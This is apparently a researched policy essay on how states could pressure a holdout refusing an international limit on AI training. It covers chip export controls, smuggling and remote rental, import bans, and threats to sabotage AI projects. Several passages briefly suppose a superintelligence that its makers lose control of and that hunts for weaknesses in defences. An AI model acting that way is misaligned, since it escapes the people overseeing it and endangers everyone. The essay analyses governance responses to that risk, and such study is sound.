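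The effect on Chinese models is less clear. They have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, despite the shortage. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) notes that DeepSeek released R1 just over four months after OpenAI released o1, a model of similar ability. Chinese companies might have caught up completely without the controls, but nobody can test that. Some of them clearly feel the shortage. When the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, the president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said the change "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

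American policy has also changed repeatedly, which makes its effect harder to judge. In January 2026 the government stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200, an older Nvidia chip, and began considering applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending that October. It then stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

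### Smuggling, renting and domestic production

Smugglers buy chips for one country and send them on to another. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared trade records from 2024 and 2025. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in that period, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons. According to a US indictment described in wallstreet:online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*, smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers so that inspectors would not notice the real ones were gone.

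According to a study reported by The Indian Express, numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models also suggest that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell these chips to China.

Chinese companies could also rent access to American AI chips they couldn't buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, partly because data centres there served customers in China. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a new rule that, according to BIS (2026), is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls.

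A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a certain amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the owner later rents them to such a company. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for many American-owned companies there.

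The rule may not survive a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. The agency now claims it had this authority all along.

China's chip industry is growing, but from a low base. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, expects about $12 billion in revenue from these chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia this year, and that Huawei's best chip delivers about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Memory is the main bottleneck, and without foreign supplies of it, Huawei's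 output could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

China also has difficulty manufacturing advanced chips. ASML cannot sell China its most advanced machines, so the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has to use older ones. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* reports that this limits SMIC to a process several generations old. Chung complains that the rules still let China buy machines good enough to make Huawei's AI chips, and that TSMC once supplied Huawei with millions of advanced chips because it failed to check its customers.

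### Slowing a race or enforcing a limit

Chip controls are better at keeping a country behind than at enforcing a fixed limit on training. In a race, China's share of the world's computing power matters, and that share could fall even while Huawei's sales rise. But whether a country can exceed a fixed limit depends on how many chips it has, and China already has plenty.

The draft treaty would limit training to 10²⁴ FLOP. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 750 H100s would reach that limit in about 16 days. A Chinese company could therefore train a model at the limit while renting few enough chips to stay under the American threshold. If 1 per cent of the chips ChinaTalk estimates China has were in one data centre, they could reach the limit in about ten hours. Export controls could stop China from going far beyond the limit only if doing so took many times more chips than China had.

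The MIRI team expects an outsider's stock of chips to shrink as the chips break down and become obsolete. This would take years, and China can replace some of its losses with Huawei's chips. A coalition that slowed down would benefit sooner if the chip shortage also slowed China, because a slower rival takes longer to catch up, as the earlier lead-time calculation showed.

Denying chips to the United States would hardly work. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in theory stop supplying American companies. But those companies already own most of the world's AI chips, TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, and all three countries rely on American military protection. The United States also claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, so it could retaliate by obstructing the coalition's own chip industry.

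A smaller state with no chip industry would be the easiest to stop, if the coalition acted early enough. CNAS reports that a 2025 agreement with the United States provided for the United Arab Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A government with that many chips could later refuse a treaty and continue training for years. Selling access to chips over the internet would be safer because the supplier could end it at once. Chung also recommends this for China, but the November rule restricts that trade.

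### Closing markets to uncertified states

A coalition could also restrict what the holdout sells. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and others proposed that an international body certify states instead of individual companies. It would check whether each government enforced common safety standards on AI developers in its territory. Members would ban imports of products that relied on AI developed in uncertified states, and could refuse to sell chips to those states. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Trager and others suggest applying the standards to models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

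Certifying states makes each government responsible for its own companies, so an international inspector doesn't have to examine every model. It also gives companies a reason to lobby for regulation, because a company in an uncertified state would lose foreign customers no matter how careful it was.

Civil aviation has a similar arrangement. The United States rates other countries' aviation authorities against international safety standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to American cities. After the United States downgraded India in January 2014, India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015. But India had already accepted the standards and only had to pay for better enforcement, while a government that refuses an AI agreement might have to give up models it considered essential to its security.

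Members would have to decide which products rely on AI. They could easily recognise a chatbot, but not a car part whose designers had used a forbidden model. If they banned only AI services, as the MIRI team suggests, the holdout would lose little of its trade. If they banned everything AI had helped make, they might have to stop importing nearly all its goods. An import ban also does little to stop people from using open-weight models, which anyone can download.

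A ban on the holdout's AI would help members' own companies, which would no longer have to compete with foreign developers that spent less on safety. This makes the threat of a ban more credible than one that would only hurt members. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures were credible for the same reason. But refrigerators made with CFCs cooled food no better than others, whereas a holdout's AI could become much better than anything its rivals were allowed to build. Members would then lose more each year by going without it, and support for the ban would weaken as the holdout became more dangerous.

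Such a ban could be enough to make a smaller state accept the agreement if its companies need foreign customers. China would lose some export revenue, but its companies have a large domestic market, and a ban wouldn't affect AI that the government builds for its army. If the United States were the holdout, the members would lose AI services that many of their businesses use and would face American retaliation, which was enough to weaken the global minimum tax and delay the shipping framework. The United States is in a better position to use trade restrictions itself. The Vanguard USA reports that under the November rule, Washington may restrict imports from countries that let companies evade its chip controls.

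### Threatening to sabotage a project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could restrain great powers without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. A state that built superintelligence might dominate its rivals, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone, so its rivals would prefer to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

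According to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, a rival could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, it might attack the data centre or its power supply. They want governments to agree on which actions would provoke which responses, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that a standoff based on threats to sabotage rivals' AI projects would stay stable. Each government would have to see how far its rivals had got and be able to damage their projects. Companies would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let foreign governments in. Any company or government that took the threat seriously would try to improve its security, and if it succeeded, the threat would stop working. They consider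 the risk of war high in such a world but low under an internationally agreed halt.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let members take "protective actions" against any state credibly moving towards superintelligence, whether or not it had joined. The MIRI team describes escalating from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases, members could destroy the hardware while trying to limit harm to people nearby.

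*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that countries that join a ban might have to use military force against a holdout, or even fight a war if the holdout escalated. It argues that they should say so clearly beforehand, because a holdout that knew they would attack would probably give in.

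### What happened when states used force against nuclear programmes

The evidence from nuclear weapons is weaker than supporters of this option suggest. The website cites the limited American strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with international inspectors, which left other governments knowing less about its programme. The United States and Iran were at war the following year.

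Sabotage and bombing have a mixed record too. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 of Iran's machines for enriching uranium, but Iran replaced them and continued. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq began a larger programme in secret. These attacks may still have caused delays. Iran had no nuclear weapon 15 years after Stuxnet, though diplomacy, sanctions and its own caution may explain that just as well.

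The MIRI team cites North Korea as an example of how other states punish a country that breaks a shared rule. Most of the world imposed severe sanctions, but North Korea kept its nuclear weapons. The website replies that North Korea has never used them, because its leaders don't want to die. Deterrence worked in that case after the country had the weapon, but it may not work after a country builds a superintelligence that its own makers cannot control.

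### Detection, escalation and nuclear-armed targets

A coalition that relies on threats must know when to act. Analysts can use satellites to find a large data centre and estimate its electricity use, but not to tell whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. If one of 100 large data centres contained a forbidden project, and intelligence agencies judged each site correctly nine times out of ten, they would probably flag the right site, but also about ten others that had no such project.

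Whistleblowers and spies inside the companies could reduce the error. The MIRI team proposes that members share intelligence, protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. But detection gets harder with time. CNAS cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,600 in four years.

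It is also hard to say what should trigger an attack. A company approaches superintelligence through many small improvements, which are harder to recognise as a threat than a missile launch, and none of them may seem worth a war. The holdout could advance in small steps and dare its rivals to respond. Scher and colleagues' fixed training threshold at least gives members a definite line, but a state that hadn't accepted the treaty wouldn't agree that crossing it justified an attack.

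The most serious objection to a strike is that the governments most likely to refuse have nuclear weapons. A strike makes sense only if it removes more danger than it adds. Suppose a coalition thinks that a rival's project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a strike would reduce this to 4 per cent but carry a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war. If the coalition considers the two disasters equally bad, the strike would lower the total risk slightly, from 10 to about 9 per cent. But if the rival could rebuild quickly, so that the strike reduced the AI danger only to 7 per cent, the total risk would rise to about 12 per cent.

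Supporters reply that covert cyberattacks are less likely to start a war than bombs, and that a credible threat may never have to be carried out. They also think the chance of an AI catastrophe is far higher than 10 per cent, which would justify much greater risks. But a government's threat is credible only if the government shares that belief. The website gives the example of a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies, and concedes that such a leader might take the gamble. Such a leader would probably also doubt that other governments were frightened enough to risk a nuclear war.

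The members would have little legal basis for using force. The United Nations Charter allows states to use force in self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. The Security Council can also authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States, China and Russia, can veto it. The Council could therefore authorise an attack on a smaller holdout if no permanent member vetoed it, but never on the United States or China.

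Of the three kinds of pressure (denying chips, closing markets and threatening sabotage), only mutual threats of sabotage are designed for rivals of similar strength. China and the United States could probably each damage the other's data centres, and neither would need the other's consent to threaten it. A coalition of Europe, Japan and Canada could not credibly threaten either country. It might be able to threaten a smaller state, unless that state had nuclear weapons or a powerful ally.

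### Preparing for the holdout to succeed

If pressure fails, the members can try to make the holdout's AI less dangerous to themselves. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called for "defensive acceleration", which means investing heavily in technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. Governments could pay to find and repair flaws in widely used software, which would make AI-assisted cyberattacks harder. To defend against biological attacks, they could stockpile masks, improve ventilation in public buildings, and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders.

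These measures don't need the holdout's cooperation and work the same way whichever government refuses. They are also useful if no government refuses, because criminals can misuse AI that an agreement permits. A slowdown could allow time to put the measures in place, just as Anthropic says its six-week delay allowed time to fix security problems.

Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some technologies, including biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. The COVID-19 pandemic illustrates their concern. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but no large country approved a fully tested vaccine until that December, long after the virus had spread around the world. A faster response is possible, but an attacker might release several diseases at once.

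Defence also conflicts with restraint. The best tool for finding software flaws may be a highly capable AI model, so members that stopped improving their models might have to defend themselves with weaker AI than their attackers had. They could allow more powerful models for defence only, but a model that can find security flaws can also exploit them, and every company would claim its work was defensive. McBride and Thierer would avoid the problem by keeping the United States ahead, which means giving up the slowdown.

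None of these defences is likely to stop a superintelligence that nobody could control, because it could look for weaknesses its opponents had not thought of. They make more sense against criminals, hostile governments and moderately capable AI. People who mainly fear superintelligence have more reason to work on delaying it, or on giving the holdout better safety methods.

### When pressure makes a later agreement harder

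Pressure could make a government less willing to join later or less able to trust an offer. China's foreign ministry called the November chip rule "economic coercion" and promised countermeasures, according to wallstreet:online. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test a fragile truce between China and the United States. But three days after Washington released the rule, Xi told Trump they should coordinate on AI safety, Global Times reported. So far the two countries have held talks despite the chip controls, although neither has been asked in those talks to limit training.

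China can also apply pressure. In October 2025 it announced worldwide export controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. The United States then suspended for a year a rule extending its trade blacklist to companies owned by those already on it, and China suspended its own controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes the exchange. Chung fears that allies will learn from such deals that Washington will trade its controls away, and so have less reason to enforce their own. But a government that could never lift its controls would have nothing to offer in return for a limit on training.

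Threats of sabotage could do more lasting damage. A government that expected an attack would put its data centres underground, spread its chips over many sites and hide its progress. If it later wanted to join an agreement, it would have to open those sites to inspectors from the countries that had threatened them. Other governments would also find it harder to confirm that it had declared all its sites.

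Chip controls encourage the holdout to build a supply chain that the coalition can't cut off. In November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind (Reuters, via AsiaOne). CNAS warns that heavy reliance on restrictions could also push American allies towards other suppliers. Inspectors can track chips most easily when a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all of them, so a separate Chinese industry would weaken both verification and the coalition's leverage.

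Pressure probably does the least harm when the holdout knows how to end it. The members could publish the conditions for lifting their restrictions and honor them even if China remained a strong competitor. The current American controls set no such conditions, because their purpose is to preserve a lead. They also give some Chinese companies a reason to oppose a deal. Huawei, for example, would have to compete with Nvidia for Chinese customers if the controls ended.
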